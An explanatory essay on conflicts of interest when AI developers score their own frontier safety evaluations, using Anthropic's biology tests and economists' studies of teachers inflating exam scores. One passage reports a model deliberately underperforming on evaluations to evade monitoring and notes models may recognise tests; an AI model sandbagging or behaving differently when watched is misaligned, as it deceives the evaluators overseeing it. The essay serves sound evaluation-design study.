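# Who Should Score Frontier AI Safety Evaluations When Developers Have a Stake in the Result

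## How are frontier safety evaluations scored, and what does the developer stand to gain?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a release, and sometimes after it, developers and outsiders run safety evaluations, which are tests or reviews of whether a model can do dangerous things, behaves badly, or has adequate safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper written with Google's support, describes four common kinds. Capability tests check whether the model could enable large-scale harm, such as a biological weapon or an automated cyberattack. Propensity tests check for deception, sabotage and other behavior nobody asked for. In safeguard tests, people try to get around the model's protections. Uplift studies examine what a malicious person could accomplish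 with the model's help.

The results have consequences because developers have promised to act on them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, describes their usual practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An internal team checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards and then checks whether they work well enough for it to go ahead. So the company that would pay for the safeguards usually also decides whether the model needs them.

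Schools have a similar conflict of interest when they mark their own pupils' high-stakes exams, and economists have measured how schools respond. How closely this resembles developers scoring their own safety evaluations depends on what those evaluations involve.

### Seven steps, followed through one biology test

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with looser and stricter safeguards. Anthropic had to determine, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Its *System Card* (2026), released with the models, gives enough detail to follow how it reached its answer from start to finish.

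The developer first chooses the tests. Anthropic used red teaming, in which experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help; a tabletop exercise; and five automated tests, three on known weapons and two on novel ones. Outsiders built several of these. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped to write the virology tests, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied a task on designing RNA sequences. But Anthropic decides which tests to keep, and it plans to drop one SecureBio test because it doubts that a good score on it predicts anything biologically workable.

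The threshold is the result at which consequences change. Anthropic's safety policy has two for this area. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and "CB-2" if it can substitute for the few world-class specialists needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic wrote both definitions, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a revision to the CB-2 definition. Individual tests also have numerical marks, such as 0.80 on two long virology tasks, but a score above the mark only counts as "notable" and doesn't determine whether the model has reached CB-1 or CB-2.

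Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. It matters because a released model refuses dangerous questions, and on a capability test a refusal looks the same as ignorance. Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes it refuse, for the red teaming and several of the CB-1 scores, though even that version occasionally refused. Time, tools and hints also affect results. On Dyno's RNA task, the model normally had two hours and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In a second condition, Anthropic gave it eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, 24 hours and two million tokens, and its results improved on every measure. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute admitted that its elicitation was still far from what a well-motivated attacker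 could get out of a model.

Then someone has to run the test. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, with eight attempts per model on the RNA task.

Anthropic used several kinds of scorer. Expert reviewers rated the red-team scenarios from 0 to 4 for uplift and from 0 to 3 for feasibility. Dyno graded the RNA work against the rubric it applies to human candidates. Independent specialists graded the tabletop exercise, and software graded most of the rest. Human scorers sometimes disagreed. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it zero.

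Evaluation scores still have to be interpreted. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 0.80 mark on both virology tasks, and the biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, but concluded that it fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported literature and bad calibration. These reasons are fairly specific, but the conclusion can't be calculated from the scores. In June, Anthropic had called the same decision about its previous model "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

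The last step is publication. Anthropic issues a system card with each release and periodically issues a longer risk report, with some material removed from the public version.

Anthropic documents all this more fully than the law requires of most companies, and the division of labour is typical. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, how people interpret the results and what the public sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days.

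### In-house, hired and independent

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluations on a spectrum. Developers conduct first-party evaluations themselves and hire contractors to conduct second-party evaluations. Third-party evaluations are independent, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) links to a lack of commercial and contractual ties to developers.

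The industry uses "third-party" more loosely. Hurel and colleagues apply it to any organisation other than the developer. The Frontier Model Forum also applies it to specialists who only add capacity to an internal team. A company that reports third-party testing may therefore mean testing by a contractor.

Being a separate organisation is a weak test of independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) considers whether evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue the work over time. The paper opens with Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which took part in an international test of AI agents in 2025. Kenyan researchers built tasks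 on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. Dyno's role with Mythos 5.1 looks similar in one respect, because Dyno also took part without controlling the test. It supplied and graded a task, while Anthropic ran the model and decided what the grade meant for the threshold.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets minimum standards for evaluators, who must keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on the outcome. Under many arrangements, the developer even decides whether to bring in an outside evaluator. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy 25% on third-party replication because it promised outside tests of safeguards only where the developer considered them warranted. This is partly changing.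 In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded assessments, which give outside evaluators employee-like access.

### What rides on the score

The developer's most obvious stake is the release date. Developers compete on capability and speed while also judging whether their own products are too risky to sell. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest that puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

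Safeguards cost money and drive away customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It released the less guarded Mythos 5 to a small group. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using work by outside users of GPT-6 Astra, "with significant compute cost". It also planned to restrict the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first.

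Developers' legal exposure is growing. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law of July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. Anthropic already maintains a compliance framework for California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice. Courts have not settled what reasonable care means for these systems, and Brundage and colleagues expect that audits could serve as evidence. Plaintiffs could presumably use a bad result against a developer, just as the developer could use a good one in its defence.

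Bad publicity after a disclosed incident gives a developer a reason to disclose less next time. A company that pays for careful testing and safeguards also competes with careless companies that can make much the same claims for less money.

Developers also have reason to want accurate results, since missing a real danger may harm them badly. Sometimes little money depends on the verdict. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as its predecessor even though it judged that neither model had reached CB-2. Developers are most tempted to favor a lenient result when a single finding would add a safeguard, delay a launch or shut out paying customers.

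### The incentive points two ways

The developer gains from a low score on a dangerous-capability test. The easiest way to get one is weak elicitation, such as leaving some refusals in place, allowing less time, withholding a useful tool, or stopping after a few attempts. None of these choices requires altering a result, and each can have an innocent explanation, such as a deadline or a budget.

On a behaviour or safeguard test the developer gains from a high score. SecureBio has a test called BioTIER, on which a good model refuses high-risk biology prompts and answers harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, against more than 90% for the best performers, and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones. OpenAI would have liked the first figure to be higher. (SecureBio tested at OpenAI's invitation and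 published the figure all the same.)

A developer benefits from low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities and high scores on tests of safeguards, and weak testing often produces both. A capable model looks harmless when testers don't try hard to draw out its capabilities, and a leaky safeguard looks sound when attackers don't try hard to get past it.

Developers have less room to understate dangerous capabilities because they also sell capable models. A company can't easily advertise a model as excellent at biology while certifying it as mediocre, at least where the two sets of tests overlap. The Mythos 5.1 system card plays down the model as a substitute for scarce weapons expertise, but it also reports that the model leads on most of Anthropic's internal and partner benchmarks in the life sciences, including protein design.

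By contrast, a school nearly always gains from a high score, so anyone checking its marks knows to look for inflated ones.

### How far the exam comparison goes

Most of the seven steps have a counterpart in an exam hall.

| Safety evaluation | School exam | Who did it for Mythos 5.1's biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Setting the paper | Anthropic, partly with partners' tests |
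| Setting the threshold | Fixing the pass mark | Anthropic |
| Elicitation | The pupil's effort in sitting the exam | Anthropic and the experts using the model |
| Running it | Administering and proctoring the exam | Mostly Anthropic |
| Scoring | Marking | Expert reviewers, Dyno and software |
| Interpreting | Comparing the mark with the pass mark | Anthropic |
| Publishing | Publication of results | Anthropic |

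Proctoring means supervising a test while the examinee takes it, which is a separate job from marking. The comparison between school exams and AI evaluations is weakest for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, because pupils supply their own effort while a model's performance depends heavily on what the tester provides. AI results also leave far more room for interpretation than a school exam, where a 49 fails once the pass mark is set at 50.

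Small sample sizes are another problem. Economists who study exams have many thousands of pupils, so they can look for patterns such as bunching, an excess of results just on the favourable side of a threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has one of the larger testing programmes, assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. That is too few to detect bunching, so the evidence on how examiners respond to incentives may apply better to AI evaluations than the methods for detecting those responses.

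Pupils also know they are sitting an exam, and nearly all want to pass, whereas a model may not recognise a test and may behave differently if it does. Anthropic's August risk report lists as one limitation that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A suspiciously low score could therefore come from the developer's choices or from deliberate underperformance by the model, and a marker who sees only the answers may not be able to tell which.

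Much of the evidence is secret, often for good reason. Publishing detailed biology tests could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in a model's training data. Because Dyno's sequences are unpublished, Anthropic is confident the model had not seen them. But secrecy also makes bad scoring harder to detect, and Brundage and colleagues think legitimate reasons fall well short of explaining all the current gaps in disclosure.

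The deepest difference is validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. A maths exam more or less tests maths, but the Frontier Model Forum raises the possibility that questions about pathogens measure general microbiology rather than the ability to build a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges that its biology assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and can't definitively predict misuse. Updating a test can also change the results. Before Anthropic updated a virology test that uses images, two of its older models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, scored 0.59 and 0.56. After the update, they scored 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic regards differences of that size as meaningless, which seems fair, but Mythos 5.1 cleared the mark for notable capability on one of the long virology tasks by only 0.01.

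## What happens when schools score their own pupils' exams?

The Regents Examinations help decide who graduates from New York State's public high schools. For years each school scored its own pupils' papers, and the state used to require teachers at the school to rescore any maths or science paper that fell just short of a pass. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Dee, Dobbie and colleagues used New York City's records to estimate how often teachers turned a narrow fail into a pass, and to examine what happened when the state stopped schools from scoring their own pupils' exams.

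### How the schools did the scoring

Pupils took Regents exams in five core subjects: English, maths, science, US history and global history. Scores ran from 0 to 100. A pupil needed at least 65 in all five for a Regents diploma, while 55 could earn a lesser one that the state was phasing out. The papers mixed multiple-choice questions with written answers, including essays in English and history. Teachers from the pupil's own school marked everything, though not necessarily the pupil's own teacher, and used a chart to convert raw points into the final score. Only the graders had the chart, so they could see how one more point would change a pupil's score, but pupils couldn't aim for exactly 65.

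The state did try to keep the scoring honest. Two teachers rated each essay independently, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than a point. Maths and science teachers worked in small committees that split up the written questions. If a maths or science paper scored between 60 and 64, a different teacher had to rate the written answers again, and principals could order the same for papers between 50 and 54. But all these teachers worked at the same school, and the rescoring rules covered only papers that had just failed, so no rule required rescoring a 66 that deserved a 63.

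State officials had signs that schools were scoring exams too generously. *Manipulation in the Grading of New York's Regents Examinations* (Dee, Jacob and McCrary, 2011) reports that the education department's own experts re-scored a random selection of papers from June 2005 and gave 80% of them a lower score than the school had. In 34% of cases, the gap was probably large enough to substantially change the pupil's final grade. But these reviews covered very few schools, and schools continued to score their own pupils' exams. According to *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later used the state's freedom of information law to get nearly a decade of scores, and asked economists to look for manipulation.

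### The spike at 65

On the June 2009 US history exam, Dee and colleagues counted 395 pupils across the state with a score of 64 and 6,412 with a score of 65. Higher up the scale, 3,957 pupils scored 76 and 3,987 scored 77, the sort of difference one would expect between neighbouring scores.

A spike like that is an example of bunching. It shows that teachers raised some papers, but to work out how many, economists have to estimate what the counts would have been if teachers had ignored the pass mark. They do it by leaving out the scores near the mark, fitting a smooth curve through all the others, and reading off what the curve predicts for the gap. The 2019 study used a sixth-degree polynomial, fitted separately for each subject and sitting:

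F(s) = π₀ + π₁s + π₂s² + … + π₆s⁶ + λ(s) + error

Here F(s) is the number of papers with score s, and the π terms make up the smooth curve. The λ term applies only to scores near a pass mark. It measures how far the actual count at each of these scores is above or below the curve, and it keeps these suspect scores from distorting the curve.

The hard part of this method is usually deciding how wide the suspect range is, but New York's rules helped. The range for the 65 mark began at 60, because compulsory re-scoring began there, and ended at the highest score a failing paper could reach with one extra raw point. In maths and science, that was normally 65 itself. In English, the range had to be wider because one more point on an essay typically added four points to the final score, turning a 63 into a 67.

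Suppose 4,000 pupils sit a maths exam with these (invented) results around the pass mark:

| Score | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers the curve predicts | 96 | 98 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 |
| Papers counted | 62 | 60 | 56 | 54 | 48 | 322 |
| Difference | −34 | −38 | −44 | −48 | −56 | +216 |

There are 220 fewer papers than expected below the pass mark and 216 more than expected at it. If teachers moved papers up to the mark, the two numbers should be about equal, as they were in the real data. Both numbers are noisy, so the method averages them to get 218. That is about 5% of all the papers, but 44% of the 500 that should have just failed.

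Dee and colleagues studied 1.6 million core exams taken between 2004 and 2010. They estimated that teachers raised the scores on 43.9% of the papers that would have fallen just short of a cutoff, or 5.7% of all papers.

Correcting mistakes is unlikely to explain the extra papers at the pass marks. Teachers did have to look again at many papers in this range, and a second look will catch real errors. But honest corrections would have lowered some scores as well as raising others, and wouldn't have stopped at the pass mark. In maths and science, nearly all the extra papers scored exactly 55 or 65. Younger pupils in the same city took state tests that also had important cutoffs, but the state scored those centrally, and their results show no spike. The economists also found a spike, though a smaller one than on similar exams, in a June 2001 chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice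 questions. That spike is hard to attribute to generous marking of written answers.

The practice was widespread among schools. Teachers raised 24% of the papers that fell just short at schools at the 10th percentile, compared with 56% at the 90th, and no sizeable group of schools had a rate near zero. A pupil with a borderline paper therefore had a much better chance of passing at some schools than at others. The pupils' income, ethnicity and earlier test scores explained very little of the difference between schools.

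### Taking the scoring away

The *Wall Street Journal* published its story in February 2011. In May, the state's Board of Regents banned the re-scoring of near misses, and the instructions for that June's exams limited schools to rating each written answer once, in every subject. In October, the board ruled that from January 2013 teachers could no longer score their own pupils' exams. New York City started early with a pilot for the June 2012 exams, in which 164 of its 330 high schools took part in central scoring by teachers from other schools.

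Dee and colleagues estimated the share of just-failing papers that teachers lifted to 65 or above in each of four Junes:

| June | Who scored | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with re-scoring | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central sites for pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central sites for all | 0.6% | 1.4% |

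(The 2010 figures are higher than the 44% average partly because they cover only the 65 mark, which by then mattered to almost everyone.)

The fall in 2011 is the largest in the table but the harder one to interpret, because every school came under the ban at once, four months after newspapers had exposed the practice. Some teachers may have stopped because they no longer had an official reason to reopen a paper, and others because they thought someone was now checking.

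The 2012 results are much easier to interpret because the main difference between the two groups of schools was who did the scoring. Both groups gave the same exams in the same month under the same ban, and both had lived through the same scandal. Manipulation fell by nearly 17 percentage points in the pilot schools and by less than one point in the others. City officials hadn't used any formula to choose the pilot schools, and pupils there had earlier test scores similar to those of pupils at the other schools. If bad publicity or a general change of heart had been responsible, the other schools should have improved as well.

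Nobody tried central scoring while re-scoring was still allowed, so we can't tell from the pilot whether it would have been enough without the ban. Central scoring also removed the scorer's ties to the pupil and to the school at the same time, so we can't tell which tie mattered. But the new scorers were also teachers, so the state didn't need a different profession to do the scoring.

### What the extra points did to pupils

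Dee and colleagues compared pupils in the suspect range with pupils safely above it, before and after the reforms. They couldn't directly compare pupils whose scores teachers raised with pupils whose scores they left alone, because the data don't identify which individual papers were raised. Teachers may also have picked pupils who were likely to do well anyway. The method they used assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the reforms. The gap between their graduation rates was fairly steady until 2010, which supports this assumption.

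After the reforms, pupils in the suspect range became 27.2 percentage points less likely to pass at the first attempt and 4.6 points less likely to graduate. If the lost passes caused the whole fall in graduation, then raising a failing score to a pass had increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points (4.6 divided by 27.2). So roughly one in six of the pupils whose scores teachers had been raising to a pass would not have graduated otherwise.

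But a raised score also made a pupil about 10 percentage points less likely to complete the courses for an advanced diploma. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 5.1 points. The likely explanation is that pupils who failed had to study the subject again, and some then knew it well enough to go further. About half of the pupils who failed because of the reforms retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma.

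The teachers' generosity therefore helped some pupils a great deal and deprived others of a useful warning. It added about 1,000 graduates a year across the city.

### Why the teachers did it

Pressure on schools does not appear to explain why teachers raised scores. New York began judging high schools partly on Regents results in 2002–03, under the federal No Child Left Behind law, and the city later added letter grades that depended heavily on pass rates. Teachers raised 60% of just-failing papers in 2001 and 2002, before either system existed, and 42% in 2008–2010. Schools that had missed their federal targets raised 44.1%, compared with 43.8% at schools that had met them. Schools with a D or an F from the city raised papers about as often as schools with an A or a B.

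Bonuses didn't explain the inflated scores either. In a randomised trial between 2007 and 2010, the city offered some schools up to $3,000 for each unionised member of staff if the school met its targets, which included Regents pass rates. Teachers at those schools raised the scores of 41% of just-failing papers, compared with 44% at schools not offered a bonus.

Teachers also raised the scores on 37% of just-failing papers in physics, chemistry and advanced maths. Pupils took these exams by choice to earn a better diploma, so teachers were probably not just trying to get them through high school.

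Manipulation did seem to depend on which teachers did the scoring. Its level in 2004–2006 strongly predicted its level in 2007–2009 in departments that kept the same staff, but hardly at all in those where the staff had turned over completely. Teachers also seem to have used what they knew about individual pupils, since they were less likely to inflate a borderline score if the pupil had a record of absences or bad behaviour. Dee and colleagues conclude, largely by ruling out the alternatives, that teachers probably wanted to spare their pupils the consequences of failing, but they admit that they can't establish the motive definitively.

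The bonus trial may not prove much. The bonus went to the whole school and depended on attendance and graduation as well as exam results, so a teacher who raised one paper's mark barely changed the odds of getting it. The trial also failed to improve teachers' attendance or pupils' achievement, which suggests that the bonus was a weak incentive in general. Stronger pressure can produce cheating. In Atlanta, where principals and the school system pressed teachers hard for better results, Andrews notes that teachers in several struggling schools systematically changed pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt's study of Chicago's elementary schools found that manipulation responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

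The New York evidence shows that scores can be heavily skewed in one direction even when the scorers have no financial stake, though it doesn't show that financial stakes are harmless. This matters for AI because several of the usual safeguards deal only with money, such as the rule in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that an evaluator's pay must not depend on the outcome. That rule is worth having, but a similar one would not have removed the spike at 65, because the teachers weren't being paid for passes. A developer's safety staff could have no shares or bonus and still want a good result for colleagues who have spent a year on a model. They may also sincerely believe that the model is safe. Giving the scoring to people from another school dealt with the teachers' motive without anyone having to identify it.

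### Sweden and England

*The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests* (Diamond and Persson, 2016) found significant manipulation around grade boundaries in Sweden too, where teachers have discretion in grading these tests. According to Dee and colleagues' summary of the results, a raised score led to between half a year and a year of extra education, with larger effects for weaker pupils and some evidence of higher earnings later. Diamond and Persson had to compare pupils inside the range where teachers could raise a score with pupils just outside it. Their estimate therefore depends more on the two groups being alike than the New York estimate does, because New York had a reform that ended the manipulation.

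In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's A levels in England, the exams most university applicants take at 18, because of the pandemic. Schools instead had to submit the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved. Two teachers signed off each grade, and the head of the school declared the grades accurate. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by England's exam regulator, called the combined results "implausibly high". The share of grades at B or above would have risen from 51.1% in 2019 to 65%, a far larger rise than in any previous year.

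Ofqual had planned for this with a statistical model that adjusted teachers' grades in line with each school's past results. The public wouldn't accept the model, and in August the government gave every pupil the higher of the two grades, usually the teacher's. The next year, teachers graded pupils on actual work, such as class tests and mock exams, and results rose again before exams returned.

| Year | How pupils got their A-level grades | Share at A or above |
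|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020 | Teachers' predictions, or the model's grade if higher | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessment of pupils' work | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, with lenient grading | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams, with near-normal grading | 26.5% |
| 2026 | Exams | 28.3% |

The first three figures come from Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, 2021* (2021), and the last from Ofqual's *A Level and level 3 results 2026 at a glance* (2026). Ofqual, the regulator, decided how far grades would fall after 2021, so the fall doesn't measure how generous the teachers had been. According to the *Guide to AS and A level results in England, summer 2022* (2022), Ofqual aimed for a point about midway between 2019 and 2021. Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, summer 2023* (2023) describes a planned return to the old standard, with some allowance for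 disruption. The earlier rise is better evidence of teachers' generosity. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, compared the 2020 grades with those of earlier years and found that teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average.

### Leniency without cheating

Very little of this looks like fraud. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. They knew that every year some pupils have a bad day, but they couldn't know which ones would.

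Predictions of this kind can add up to a large error even when each one is reasonable. Imagine ten pupils who would each get a B seven times out of ten and a C the other three. Each pupil's most likely grade is a B, so a careful teacher who follows the instructions predicts ten Bs, when only about seven of the pupils would have got a B in the exam. An inspector who checked the predictions one by one would find nothing to correct.

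In 2021, exam boards checked teachers' grades by reviewing samples of pupils' work from schools and querying grades that worried them. *Just 195 of 5.7m teacher grades changed after exam board reviews* (Booth, 2021) reported that the reviews changed 0.003% of grades, 179 downwards and 16 upwards. Ofqual was reassured that pupils' work largely supported the grades, but it also suggested that teachers may have repeatedly given pupils the benefit of the doubt across the many pieces of work they could choose from. Both can be true, because if a teacher selects the work and settles each close call in the pupil's favour, the evidence in the file will support the grade.

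An exam partly tests how good someone is at exams, and Stratton and colleagues point out that a teacher who has watched a pupil for two years may be measuring something slightly different, and not necessarily worse. The 2020 instructions weaken this defence of the teachers, because they asked specifically for the grade the pupil would have got in the exam. Teachers in England had also been optimistic long before the pandemic, and one earlier study found that their predictions for university applications overestimated 75% of applicants across their best three subjects.

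New York is harder to classify. In 2011, Dee and colleagues declined to call their findings definitive evidence of cheating because they couldn't tell what the teachers intended. A teacher who has to rescore a failing paper, and feels that rescoring should never hurt the pupil, might sincerely find an extra point. The updated 2019 study described teachers as having "purposefully manipulated" scores. That seems right as a description of the pattern, whatever individual teachers told themselves, because someone who finds an extra point in a paper scored 63 but not in one scored 73 is responding to the pass mark.

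Bunching reveals only generosity that responds to a threshold. If teachers add three points to every paper, the whole curve shifts and no spike appears. Dee and colleagues say their estimates leave out any such bias. There may have been plenty of it, since experts re-scoring for the state lowered the marks of 80% of the papers they reviewed, while the bunching method finds manipulation in about 6%. The expert reviews were small, so the comparison is only rough. To find general leniency, someone has to score the work again independently or compare the results with a test that the lenient scorers didn't mark.

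Frontier safety evaluations leave room for both problems. Where a numerical mark triggers a safeguard, a developer's staff might behave like New York's teachers and recheck only the results that would trigger it. But Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 was an overall judgement from mixed evidence, which is closer to what teachers in England did in 2021. Its staff could have resolved every doubt in the model's favour, or against it, without producing a spike in the results that an economist could detect.

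Leniency also varies between scorers. In *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020), the regulator Ofqual said that some schools had been a little optimistic and others much more so, and that this variation was arguably a stronger reason to adjust the grades than the national total. Pupils at strict schools were competing for the same university places as pupils at generous ones. Developers that score their own models may differ in the same way, and the one with the strictest staff could delay a model that its rivals would have passed.

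## How can manipulated scores be detected?

The spike at 65 was easy to see because New York's teachers were aiming at a known mark. A teacher who corrects pupils' answers before a machine scores them can raise results anywhere on the scale, so there may be no spike. In Chicago, economists instead looked for signs of tampering on the answer sheets, then checked their suspicions with a second exam. Investigators in Atlanta also examined answer sheets, then checked their suspicions with interviews.

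### Two signals in Chicago

Each May, pupils in Chicago's public elementary schools sat a multiple-choice exam in reading and maths. Schools received the papers a week or two early. After the exam, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them an obvious chance to change answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated how many teachers or administrators had cheated, using the answers to every question from 1993 to 2000 in more than 40,000 classes.

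Their first signal was a jump in scores that didn't last. If someone at the school fills in the right answers, the pupils have learned nothing extra, and the gain should vanish the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its average gain this year, and again by the same pupils' gain the following year, and combined the two:

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

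A class ranked 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If an excellent teacher lifts a class to 0.95 and the pupils then progress at an ordinary rate (0.50), the class gets only 1.15.

The second signal was improbable answers. Jacob and Levitt used pupils' other test scores and backgrounds to predict how likely each pupil was to pick each answer. They then searched every class for the block of identical consecutive answers least likely to have arisen by chance. It would be suspicious if fifteen weak pupils all got the last five questions right, but not if ten bright pupils all got the first five right, since the first questions are usually the easy ones. Three other measures tested how similar the answers were across the whole test, whether that similarity varied sharply from question to question, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

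Suspicious answers and extreme score fluctuations can each have an innocent cause, but cheating should produce both. Across most classes, the share with extreme fluctuations barely rose as the answers became more suspicious. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, it rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt extended the nearly flat trend to those classes and treated the excess above it as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred on at least one of the four tests in roughly 4–5% of classes a year (3.4% to 5.6%, depending on the cutoffs).

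Much like the New York method, this uses the unaffected part of the data to estimate what the rest should look like. It assumes that the weak relationship would have continued among the most suspicious classes if nobody had cheated, which nobody can observe. As a check, Jacob and Levitt ran the same analysis on real pupils shuffled into imaginary classes and found no cheating.

Cheating by Chicago teachers rose when more depended on the results. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Classes well above average showed no significant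 change. Pressure on schools hardly affected scoring by New York's teachers, perhaps because teachers need a stronger reason to alter an answer sheet than to find an extra point in an essay.

### The retest

*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the head of Chicago's schools invited the two economists to choose classes for a second exam in spring 2002. The district already retested about 100 classes a year, but they knew of only one case in a decade that had led to discipline. The next year's scores didn't exist yet, so they chose classes based on the current year's gains and answers. Three or four weeks after the first exam, specially trained district staff gave 117 classes a different version and closely guarded the answer sheets.

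The reading results are in the units the district used, in which a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year:

| Type of class | Classes | Gain from 2001 to the first 2002 exam | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 39 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Smaller gains, suspicious answers | 20 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip-offs | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
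| Chosen at random (reading and maths) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The last two rows make the result convincing. Staff told pupils that the retest wouldn't count, so some may not have tried, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second attempt anyway. Both effects should also have lowered scores in the honest classes with large gains, but those classes kept their gains. The maths results were less clear, as scores fell by 10.7 points in the most suspicious classes and by 3.3 in the honest classes with large gains.

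The best predictor of falls in scores on the retest was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Blocks of identical answers predicted the falls rather poorly, even though they look like strong evidence of manipulation.

The district investigated 29 classes whose scores had dropped by more than a year's progress. According to The Chicago Maroon, it fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. The retest covered only 120 classes because money was limited, although Jacob and Levitt's earlier work implied that cheating occurred in about 200 classes each year.

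### Erasures and confessions in Atlanta

Georgia's investigators had access to students' pencil marks, which the Chicago economists did not. After The Atlanta Journal-Constitution raised questions in December 2008 about some schools' scores on the state's multiple-choice exam, the state had its testing company scan the spring 2009 answer sheets for erasures and count how often someone had changed a wrong answer to the right one.

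The Governor's Office of Student Achievement, in *Statewide Analysis* (2010), explained the rule for flagging a class. If the state average is μ erasures per pupil, with a standard deviation of σ, a class of n pupils gets a flag when its own average exceeds

μ + 3σ/√n

For a class of 20 pupils, with an average of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 2.11, the limit is 3.15. If classes were random samples of the state's pupils, about one in a thousand would exceed it, but schools had an average of 4% of their classes flagged. The office rated a school of "severe concern" if at least a quarter of its classes were flagged. That group included 4% of Georgia's elementary and middle schools and 51% of those in Atlanta.

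Classes aren't random samples. Classmates share a teacher, and a teacher who tells everyone to go back over their work could produce a lot of erasures without any cheating. The office warned that a flag didn't necessarily mean cheating. But careful checking is a less convincing explanation at Atlanta's Parks Middle School, where 89.5% of classes were flagged and the flagged classes averaged 11.9 standard deviations above the state norm.

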